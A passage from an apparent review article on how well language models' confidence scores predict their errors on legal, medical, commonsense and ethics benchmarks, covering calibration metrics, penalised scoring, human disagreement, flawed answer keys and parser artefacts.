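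Calibration and failure prediction again diverged among the decision models. Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a correct holding. Perplexity's pplx-decider picked a wrong holding almost twice as often as Jev, yet its probability for "none" was better at separating questions with a correct holding from those without one, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.784. A firm could make pplx-decider more cautious by choosing "none" at a lower probability, but changing Jev's threshold would not improve how it ranks the questions.

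A second model can serve as a check, even though Moran and Whiting found that models partly agree on which legal questions are hard. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but the share of questions that people reviewed unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and Demir knows of no measured estimate of this.

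Poor calibration doesn't seem to be inherent in legal questions. Before extra training, the probabilities Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave to the answer letters had an ECE of 0.504 on the altered test. Training on 10,000 labeled questions of the same kind lowered its ECE to 0.023. Training it instead to copy Jev's probabilities, without any labels, lowered it to 0.025, below Jev's own 0.056. The trained model still picked a wrong holding in 31% to 38% of the cases where none was right, but a user could treat its probabilities as rough estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct.

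CaseHOLD still has fixed options. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* is closer to ordinary use, because it judged the legal conclusions that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity reached on cases. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which the conclusion was wrong and the system rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10:

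$$\text{HCER}=\frac{\text{wrong conclusions with confidence of at least 9}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The high-confidence error rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes, but mean confidence stayed between 8.8 for Perplexity and 9.4 for ChatGPT. The high-confidence error rate depends on both accuracy and confidence, since a system that always reports a confidence of 10 has a high-confidence error rate equal to its ordinary error rate. ChatGPT had the lowest rate and the highest mean confidence, which suggests that its low rate came from making fewer mistakes and not from being less confident in its wrong answers.

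Commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering still gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries in an evaluation cited by Demir. Some of their makers had advertised them as free of such errors. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether a confidence score could have caught the errors.

### Medicine

Medical evidence still comes mainly from multiple-choice exams. On these, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer letters were close to its accuracy, but those of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B were not. Cacioli's result is encouraging for strong models, but medicine is only part of the professional group.

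Newer work suggests that exams make the models look better than they are here as well. According to Demir, a 2026 comparison of decision models and language models found that most of them struggled to recognize when the correct medical answer was missing from the options. A patient's diagnosis may also be missing from a doctor's or chatbot's list of possibilities, so this failure is more relevant than a few points of exam accuracy.

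### Scoring professional questions with a penalty for errors

Ordinary exam scoring rewards guessing because it penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers more than blanks. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. The questions are not multiple choice, and the answers are short facts such as names, dates and numbers. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

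The score gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong one, and gives nothing for an abstention or a partly correct answer:

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points on average. The model should therefore answer when $p$ is above 50% and abstain otherwise. The test doesn't require a confidence score, but a model can do well only if it can roughly estimate whether $p$ is above 50%.

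In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8; it got 36% of the questions right, so it must have got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got more right, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, for a score of about −10. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% right but scored higher than GPT-5 because it gave a wrong answer to only 26% of the rest.

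The best model varied by field. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science and mathematics. These rankings combine knowledge with willingness to abstain, so Grok 4's lead in health doesn't necessarily mean that it is the best at identifying gaps in its medical knowledge. The published comparison also scales scores separately within each field, so it shows which model to prefer for law, but not whether models identify gaps in their knowledge better in law than in health.

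Some of the low scores come from how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on leading models and kept a set that was hard enough, which favors questions that models get wrong. GPT-5 also wrote and filtered the questions, which may have helped or hurt OpenAI's models.

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make it cautious. In their main experiments, on general factual questions, Zong and colleagues stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for an abstention, a model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure. If the penalty rises to 100 points, it should be more than 99% sure. GPT-5 mini responded much more to a larger reward for abstaining than to a larger penalty for errors. A law firm that warns a chatbot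 how damaging a false citation would be may therefore get less caution than it expects.

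## Commonsense and ethics questions

Many commonsense and ethics questions rest on people's judgment, whereas a lawyer can check the answer to an exam question against statutes and cases. In one item used by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the model must choose the more moral action, telling a classmate that she looks like she has gained weight or openly staring at a disfigured woman in the street. The correct answer is the one that human raters favored. If the raters had split 55 to 45, low confidence would be justified even in a model that interpreted both scenes perfectly.

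Commonsense and ethics questions also tend to offer few options. When the probabilities of two options must add up to 1, confidence in the chosen option can't fall below 50%. Repeated sampling helps little, because the wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same.

### Plausibility and hidden facts

Some commonsense benchmarks test judgments of plausibility. Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday situation and offers four possible continuations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares HellaSwag with similar tests, including Social IQa, which covers people's motives and likely reactions, and Physical IQA, which covers the use of objects. More than one option can be reasonable on such tests. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), people rated individual answer options for plausibility on a five-point scale.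 If two options get nearly the same rating, a model that divides its probability between them has judged the question well, even though one of them is wrong according to the answer key.

People can also disagree about whether a question is sound. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), two people checked 100 HellaSwag questions for faults. On some types of fault, the two people agreed with each other less often than a language model agreed with at least one of them.

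StrategyQA questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, are matters of fact rather than opinion, so a model that gets one wrong has missed a fact or combined the facts incorrectly. Sports Understanding is closer to StrategyQA than its wording suggests, because the answer usually depends on which sport the athlete plays.

### Current models on StrategyQA

The best recent evidence on StrategyQA comes from Mei and colleagues, who tested four reasoning models from early 2025. All four scored above 90% on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and were fairly well calibrated on both. On StrategyQA and the graduate-level questions of GPQA, their accuracy was about 10 to 20 percentage points lower and their calibration was much worse. DeepSeek R1 was the best calibrated of the four on StrategyQA, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best on most of the other sets.

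The study supports this ranking of datasets better than it supports any exact figure for StrategyQA. It charts each dataset's ECE, averaged over four prompts, without giving the values. Its main reliability diagrams also combine StrategyQA with GPQA and SimpleQA, so the strong overconfidence they show could come mostly from the other two datasets.

Lower accuracy probably explains much of the poor calibration. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude. Five datasets are a small sample, but we would expect a correlation of −1 from a model whose confidence hardly changes. Disputed answers explain less, because the doubtful answers experts found in StrategyQA's answer key would lower a perfect reasoner's accuracy by at most about six points.

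On StrategyQA, accuracy and ECE stayed about the same when Claude and o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort. Asking a model to look for flaws in its earlier reasoning lowered average ECE if the prompt included the earlier confidence score, but slightly raised it if the prompt left the score out. Claude became clearly worse calibrated after reviewing its StrategyQA answers.

Michael and colleagues found overconfidence of 0.10 on BoolQ's true-or-false trivia. This is only a rough guide to overconfidence on StrategyQA, because BoolQ tests recall more than the ability to combine facts.

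Training can improve the confidence that models state on these questions. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes C3RL, a method that trains a model to state calibrated confidence on mathematics, science and logic problems. On StrategyQA, the trained model had higher accuracy and AUROC than the alternatives tested. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was about as accurate as a model trained with an earlier method but had a much lower calibration error.

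Comparable calibration results on HellaSwag and Sports Understanding are missing for models from 2025 and 2026. High accuracy on these tests doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 gave 100% confidence for every answer.

### What the ethics benchmarks ask

Business Ethics mainly tests the vocabulary of a business course. Moral Scenarios, another MMLU subject, is closer to moral judgment. Each question describes two short scenes, and the model must judge whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each, by ordinary American moral standards as of 2020. The four options are the possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". The correct answer therefore depends on what most Americans would say, which a model could predict without any view of its own. Asking only about clear wrongs also excludes the ambiguous cases, where moral advice would be most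 useful.

The format adds a difficulty that has nothing to do with ethics. If a model judges each scene correctly with probability $q$, independently of the other, it gets the whole question right with probability

$$P(\text{right})=q^2$$

A model that assigns 90% probability to its judgment of each scene ($q=0.9$) should state 81% for the pair. If it states 90%, it will look overconfident about ethics, although its mistake is in combining probabilities. The model also has to match its pair of judgments to the right letter, so a low score can come from the format. Similarly, a high score on Business Ethics can come from knowing the vocabulary.

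Even on more natural scenarios, a correct label is limited evidence of moral understanding. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with human annotators on questions about commonsense morality, utilitarianism, virtue and other areas. The annotators agreed with one another on 88% of labels, and the strongest open model matched their majority on 86%, but models and people differed in the moral grounds they gave for those labels. Gemma 12B matched the majority on 88% of virtue questions but only 50.5% of utilitarian ones, so a single ethics score can hide large differences between areas.

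### How little 100 questions can show

Business Ethics has only 100 test questions. A model that gets 80% right makes 20 mistakes, and the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. If the model's mean confidence is 87%, its measured overconfidence is 0.07, but its true overconfidence could be from roughly zero to 0.15.

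Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance can only raise a perfectly calibrated model's score above zero. If such a model gave 20 answers at each of five confidence levels (60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%), its expected ECE would be about 0.06, because at most levels it would get a few more or fewer answers right than its confidence implied. GPT-4's ECE of 0.085 on Business Ethics, its best result on any dataset in 2023, is not much higher. Chance would have added less to GPT-4's score because it used fewer confidence levels, but a difference of a few hundredths between ethics and another benchmark family still means little.

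Moral Scenarios has 895 test questions, which reduces the standard error at 80% accuracy to 1.3 percentage points. The larger sample makes the measurement more precise, but it does not make the questions a better test of ethics.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on MMLU. They used the model's P(True) score for its own answer as its initial confidence, then replaced each score with the measured accuracy of answers that had similar scores. Among applied-ethics questions with an initial confidence of 90% to 100%, the corrected confidence was still too high when the model's written reasoning contained expressions of uncertainty, and too low when it didn't.

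The chain of thought therefore contained a sign of possible error that the confidence score did not reflect. But the same pattern appeared in all six topics the researchers charted, including nutrition and computer security, so it isn't specific to ethics. A program formed the applied-ethics group, which is not an MMLU subject, from questions with similar content. The 4,126 test questions fell into 39 overlapping groups averaging about 160 questions, and splitting one group by confidence and then by reasoning leaves far fewer questions in each part. So the direction of the error is more trustworthy than its size, especially since the direction recurs across topics.

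### Two meanings of 60% confidence

Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a moral question. A model's 60% confidence in yes might represent either the chance that yes matches the answer key or the share of people who would answer yes. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have used the same probabilities for both purposes and often describe calibration in words that fit either.

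How far the two targets differ depends on who wrote the key. If the key is the majority answer of $n$ randomly chosen people, with $n$ odd, and a share $s$ of the population would say yes, then

$$P(\text{key says yes})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}s^k(1-s)^{n-k}$$

With $s=0.6$, this gives:

| People whose majority sets the key | Chance that the key says yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
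| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

When one person chosen at random sets the key, the chance that an answer matches it equals the share of people who agree with that answer. If 60% of people agree and the key is the majority vote of 101 people, a model that knows the population well should be 98% confident of matching it.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the conflict in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people had judged each item. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the dataset's makers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed. The researchers considered a perfect predictor of the crowd, which gives each label its exact share of the votes. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its mean confidence is only 75%, which gives an ECE of 0.25.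 RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, fine-tuned for the task, got 74% right but had an ECE of 0.14, so by the usual measure it was better calibrated than the perfect predictor.

They proposed measuring the distance between the model's probabilities $f_c$ and the human shares $\pi_c$ for each item:

$$\text{distance}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c\left|f_c-\pi_c\right|$$

With two options, this distance is the gap between the model's probability of yes and the share of people who say yes. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its mean distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment brought confidence closer to accuracy overall but did little to help identify the items people disagreed about. These results come from an old model and a language task, but the argument applies to any benchmark that scores against the majority answer.

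### Do models notice when people disagree?

Models have more trouble with texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and human annotators sorted texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable annotation, agreement between a model and a held-out annotator averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the annotators. Disagreement among several models could therefore be a sign that a question is disputed.

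Repeated answers from a single model are a weaker warning sign. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of about 32 human judgments each, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They reworded the dilemmas, asked each model for as many judgments as people had given, and compared the shares of human and model judgments that called the behavior acceptable.

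When nearly all the commenters agreed, the share of a model's replies that called the behavior acceptable was close to the share of commenters who did. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the average gap between these shares rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel that combined several companies' models. With a gap of 0.34, a model might call the behavior acceptable in 84% of its replies when half the commenters did. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Two samples of 32 judgments drawn from the same evenly split population would differ by about 0.10 on average, so noise explains part of the gap but leaves a large part unexplained.

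The models in that test were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more one-sided. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save the gang's hostages. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, with varied wording and order of options. For most developers, newer models kept to the rule more consistently than older ones. An earlier study with the same kind of dilemma, by contrast, had found models closer to an even split.

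Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and classified each set of answers as mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against, or divided. GPT-4o mini matched the people's category on 65% of dilemmas, DeepSeek-V3 on 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. With only 20 dilemmas, the standard error is about 11 points, too large to rank the models. The mismatches show that a model's near-unanimous answer is poor evidence of a consensus among people.

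Training for correct answers may contribute to this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) studied models trained to reason using rewards for correct answers, as checked by a program. Where annotators disagreed a lot, this training made the models significantly worse at predicting the disagreement. The rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct, so they don't train a model to estimate how many people would choose a different one.

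### Which target to use

When a question has a factual answer, a model's confidence should be the probability that its answer is right. Suppose eleven people answer a StrategyQA question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. By the earlier formula, their majority is right 92% of the time, so a confidence of 70%, the expected share of correct votes, would be too low. If they share a misconception, their answers are not independent and the calculation fails, but the vote share is then an even worse guide to the truth.

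The case for reporting the share of people who hold each view is stronger for moral advice. Someone who asks whether to stop speaking to a relative probably gains more from learning that people are evenly divided than from a verdict given with 95% confidence. Russo and colleagues argue that people most need advice on unclear cases like this one.

But the share of people who choose an answer depends on who is asked, and the commenters on one Reddit forum don't represent humanity. An even split can also hide two groups that each agree internally. Small details change people's answers too. When Sauter and Schirmer changed the person affected from a stranger to someone close, such as a relative, support for breaking the rule rose by about 12 percentage points. Even a perfect estimate of public opinion wouldn't show whether an answer is morally right, because the majority can be wrong.

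Another difficulty is that careless annotators' mistakes look like real differences of opinion. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a statistical model of annotators' disagreements instead of treating the majority label as certain. Using more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people, they found that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators at detecting moral content in texts. They measured accuracy, but the same approach could give calibration studies a better reference than a majority vote.

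In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) recommend having a model write out the probability of each outcome, and they use a biased coin to explain why. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, anyone who wants to predict as many tosses as possible should say heads every time. A model tuned to give the best answer will do the same, so its token probabilities and the share of heads in its repeated answers may both be far from 60%. On a moral question, their recommendation would mean asking what share of a named population would agree with the answer and, separately, how likely the answer is to match the key, which would avoid much of the confusion between the two.

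*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) makes a model abstain on subjective questions when its probabilities differ too much from an estimate of the crowd's. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models can accurately state both their own probability and the crowd's for the same moral question. The Reddit dilemmas would suit such a test because they come with enough human judgments to estimate the share of people who agree.

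## How wrong answer keys, few mistakes and parsing distort the comparison

People can reasonably disagree with the answer key on moral questions. On arithmetic and law questions, the key is sometimes wrong, or the question has no clear answer. When a model rarely makes mistakes, a few such questions can hide how well its confidence predicts those mistakes.

### When the key is wrong more often than the model

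Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them with a wrong key. A model answers those 20 correctly, so the grader marks them wrong, and it makes 10 real mistakes on other questions. The researcher counts 30 errors. Say the model's confidence separates the real mistakes from right answers with an AUROC of 0.9. The 20 false errors are really right answers with the usual confidence, so their AUROC is 0.5. The measured AUROC is the average over all 30:

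$$\frac{10\times0.9+20\times0.5}{30}\approx0.63$$

In general, if a share $w$ of the counted errors comes from the key,

$$\text{measured AUROC}=(1-w)\times\text{true AUROC}+0.5\,w$$

If a weaker model gets half the questions on the same test wrong, the 20 wrong keys turn only about 10 of its right answers into errors, so $w$ is about 2% and the measured AUROC is 0.89. The same faulty test therefore distorts results much more for better models.

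A larger test doesn't help if the share of wrong keys, $w$, stays the same. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that random errors in the correctness labels bias AUROC no matter how many answers there are. In simulations in *MCQA-Eval* (2025), such errors also changed which confidence methods ranked best.

Calibration suffers less in this example. Measured accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, which raises measured overconfidence by only 0.02.

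### What the audits found

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. In one SVAMP problem about the number of bags of cookies, the text gives 14 bags but the answer key has 2. A GSM8K problem starts with ten cow stalls and later mentions twenty.

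The researchers then compared the models' error counts before and after fixing or removing the flawed questions. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for a true AUROC of 0.9.

| Benchmark | Family | Flawed questions | Share of counted errors due to flaws | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 30 of 300 | 77% | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 27 of 300 | 48% | 0.71 |
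| Object Counting | Symbolic | 9 of 200 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | Commonsense | 5 of 200 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Navigate (following directions) | Symbolic | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0.90 |

Flawed questions distort the results most on arithmetic word problems, because people wrote them by hand and models now solve nearly all the ones without flaws. The symbolic questions, which programs generated, have fewer flaws. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and flaws probably account for a larger share of stronger models' errors. The last column may be too pessimistic, because a model that notices a contradiction in a question may lower its confidence, which would put its AUROC on the flawed questions above 0.5.

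Vendrow and colleagues write that 5% of GSM8K is flawed, but their own count is 9%. The higher figure agrees with a later audit, which marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before revision and the second-highest after it.

For MMLU, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of the whole benchmark is flawed, but the share varies enormously between subjects:

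| MMLU subject | Flawed, of 100 | Most common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong key (33) |
| College Chemistry | 25 | Wrong key (21) |
| Professional Law | 18 | More than one correct option (11) |
| Business Ethics | 14 | Unclear question (14) |
| Formal Logic | 13 | More than one correct option (9) |
| Professional Accounting | 6 | No correct option (5) |
| Moral Scenarios | 3 | Unclear question (3) |
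| Professional Medicine | 1 | Unclear question (1) |
| High School Mathematics | 1 | Wrong key (1) |

Wrong answer keys can also badly distort calibration. On virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 60% on all questions and 91% on those without errors. A model with these accuracies and a constant confidence of 90% would look overconfident by 30 percentage points on all questions, but almost perfectly calibrated on those without errors.

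In law, the flaws hardly changed Claude's accuracy, which went from 75% to 77%. Some models did at least as well on the flawed law questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models memorized the answer key during training.

The flawed law questions may also help explain Cacioli's finding that confidence predicts mistakes best on professional subjects. If the 250 professional questions were representative of the pool, about 105 were law questions and about 19 of those were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 20 mistakes on all 250. When two options are both correct, a model may divide its confidence between them and is less likely to match the key. Such questions would raise AUROC. Recalculating the scores without the flawed questions would test this explanation.

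*BenchMarker* (2026) reports two or more writing flaws in 96% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 64% of MMLU questions. Most of these flaws probably don't make the answer key wrong.

### AUROC as an average over a few mistakes

Even with a perfect key, AUROC is imprecise when a model makes few mistakes. For each wrong answer $j$, let $s_j$ be the share of right answers with higher confidence, with ties counting half. AUROC is the average of these shares over the $W$ wrong answers:

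$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}s_j$$

If a model makes eight mistakes, its AUROC is an average of eight numbers, one per mistake, however many questions it got right. When right answers are plentiful, the standard error is at most about $\sqrt{A(1-A)/W}$, where $A$ is the AUROC and $W$ is the number of mistakes. For an AUROC of 0.8, this upper bound is about 0.14 with eight mistakes, 0.09 with 20 and 0.03 with 200.

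*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the revised version of the MMLU study, gives an interval for each of the 198 combinations of model and subject group. The median combination has 20 mistakes, and 28 combinations have fewer than ten. More than a third of the intervals are wider than 0.25.

| Model | Subject group | Mistakes | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formal reasoning | 8 | 0.743 | 0.446–0.977 |
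| Claude Opus 4.6 | Professional | 18 | 0.847 | 0.765–0.923 |
| GPT-5.4 | Formal reasoning | 41 | 0.539 | 0.452–0.631 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Formal reasoning | 185 | 0.503 | 0.477–0.527 |

The weakest model has the most precise result in the table. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 on formal reasoning is so imprecise that the model's confidence could be anywhere from useless to nearly perfect.

Cacioli also ran GLM-5 again three months later and compared the two runs on the same 598 questions. The runs were both right or both wrong on 98.5% of the questions, yet AUROC on formal reasoning rose from 0.609, based on three mistakes, to 0.757, based on five. Averages over all 33 models are steadier. When Cacioli left out every combination of model and subject with fewer than ten mistakes, professional subjects still had the highest average AUROC, at 0.754 against 0.642 for formal reasoning.

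Small differences in the answer key also matter for accuracy rankings. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that one or two bad questions can decide the order of the leading models.

### Bins, collapsed scores and ties

ECE can hide large errors inside a single bin. Suppose a model gives half its answers 91% confidence and gets them all right, and gives the other half 99% confidence and gets 90% of them right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero, even though every mistake has the higher confidence and AUROC is about 0.24. With twenty bins, the two halves separate and ECE is 0.09.

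ECE is also low when nearly all the confidence scores are close to overall accuracy, as in the GPT-4 example. Müller and colleagues call such an ECE "deceptively low", so they show the number of answers in each bin on their calibration plots.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that a good AUROC can also mislead. The simulation gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty and generated ten answers to each. One method scored every answer with its question's true chance of a right answer, so right and wrong answers to the same question got identical scores. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model whose confidence reflects only how hard each question is could therefore score well on both measures.

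Tied scores also limit how high AUROC can go. If 55% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones have a confidence of exactly 95%, about 30% of right-wrong pairs are ties. Each tie counts half, so AUROC can't exceed about 0.85 even if every other pair is in the right order. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, reports about this much clustering in a current model. When Qwen3-32B labeled movie-review sentences as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95%.

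With so few confidence values, a user can't choose a precise cutoff. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next confidence value and discard 39.7%.

Gaps between confidence values can also reverse a ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five sources of confidence by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Agreement among four replies came first, with an area of 0.808, when they joined the points with straight lines, which imply cutoffs that don't exist. It came last, with 0.683, when they used steps instead.

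Their remedy weights each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. If a model writes "95" but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, the expected first digit is 8.8 and the confidence becomes 93%. This produced at least 630 different values on each dataset, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the labels. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the benefit comes from having more cutoffs to choose from.

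### A parser that invented 980 confidence scores

Researchers use a program called a parser to extract the answer and confidence from each reply. Cacioli's parser looked for the word "Confidence" followed by a number. If it didn't find that, it looked for any whole number up to 100, and if there was none, it filled in 50. For gpt-oss-120b, it filled in 50 on 980 of 1,500 questions. The first version of the study treated these filled-in values as the model's own confidence and reported an AUROC of 0.530. It described this as an unusual kind of failure, in which the model's confidence varied widely but barely predicted whether its answers were correct.

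On the 518 answers with genuine confidence scores, AUROC was 0.800. The drop to 0.530 is about what we would expect from the missing values alone. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it stated a confidence, so only about 12% of right-wrong pairs had two genuine scores. In the other 88%, the filled-in values favored right and wrong answers about equally, which gives

$$0.12\times0.80+0.88\times0.50\approx0.54$$

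Cacioli also withdrew a broader conclusion. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had seemed far better than gpt-oss-120b, which suggested that training mattered more than size.

The corrected figure of 0.800 still isn't a fair basis for comparing models. The share of missing scores ranged from 59% in science to 74% in factual recall, so the remaining questions aren't a random sample. In formal reasoning, only two mistakes remained, and the AUROC interval ran from 0.128 to 0.918.

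Cacioli found the error because the raw replies were available and gpt-oss-120b never stated 50 itself. The revised study recommends reporting how many values a parser filled in and excluding those values from the analysis. On 82 questions, the parser also took DeepSeek-R1's confidence from the middle of its reasoning instead of the final answer, although correcting that changed AUROC by only 0.003.

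Errors in parsing answers can distort the comparison more than errors in parsing confidence. In Gema and colleagues' results for Human Sexuality, another MMLU subject, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all questions and 94% on those without flaws. Removing 17 flawed questions out of 100 can't raise the score that much, so refused or misread replies are a more likely explanation.

Grading is harder still when answers are free text. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two graders on the same 790 replies. One counted overlapping words and marked 25.9% correct, while the other, a small language model, marked 54.6% correct. If the answering model's mean confidence were 80%, it would be overconfident by 54 percentage points with the first grader and 25 with the second. The AUROC of the tested uncertainty score changed much less, from 0.571 to 0.599.

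Answers can be hard to parse even on multiple-choice tests. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), a Mistral model formatted its answers so badly that a second model had to interpret 97% of them. When two models used as judges graded the same 100 answers, they disagreed on 13.

### Rewording the prompt

Earlier experiments showed that a prompt's wording can change both stated confidence and token probability. Xia and colleagues measured how much the score for a fixed answer changes with the wording. They tested nine models on factual questions, using ten versions of the instruction to answer and seven of the request for a confidence score.

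Stated confidence changed most, ranging from 5% to 95% for one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series. Some of that variation may come from the different scales, because two of the seven requests used phrases such as "Almost certain", which the researchers converted to numbers.

The best method depends on the criterion. P(True) had the highest average AUROC but was sensitive to rewording: its confidence in the same GPT-4o answer ranged from 38% to 100%. The steadiest methods adjusted token probabilities or used a separate trained program, but their scores changed too little when the answer itself changed. The study didn't cover arithmetic, law or ethics, so it doesn't show whether rewording affects some types of task more than others.

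### Better scores and better keys

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid some of these problems, since they need no bins and a constant score can't be perfect unless every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a rule based on the decision whether to use an answer. A user with risk threshold $t$ accepts an answer if its confidence $s$ is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and a rejected one earns nothing. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

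$$U=\begin{cases}s&\text{if the answer is right}\\ s+\ln(1-s)&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Under the new rule, a wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 0.681 and 0.688, and were about equally good at ranking their answers. But Llama averaged −2.97 under the new rule and Mistral averaged −1.26, because Llama made more of its mistakes at nearly 100% confidence.

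The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors heavily, so it is sensitive to faulty answer keys. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of a model's answers as errors, and the model gave each of them 99% confidence, the average logarithmic score worsens by 0.09 and the Brier score by 0.02. The logarithmic penalty for an error at 100% confidence is infinite, so researchers have to cap confidence just below that, and the choice of cap can change the ranking of models that often report 100% confidence.

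Correcting wrong answer keys removes the distortion they cause. Vendrow and colleagues checked only questions that at least one model got wrong, so their method misses flawed questions on which every model matches the key. Truong and colleagues instead look for questions that strong models fail more often than weak models do, or whose results fit poorly with the rest of the test. In their best case, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

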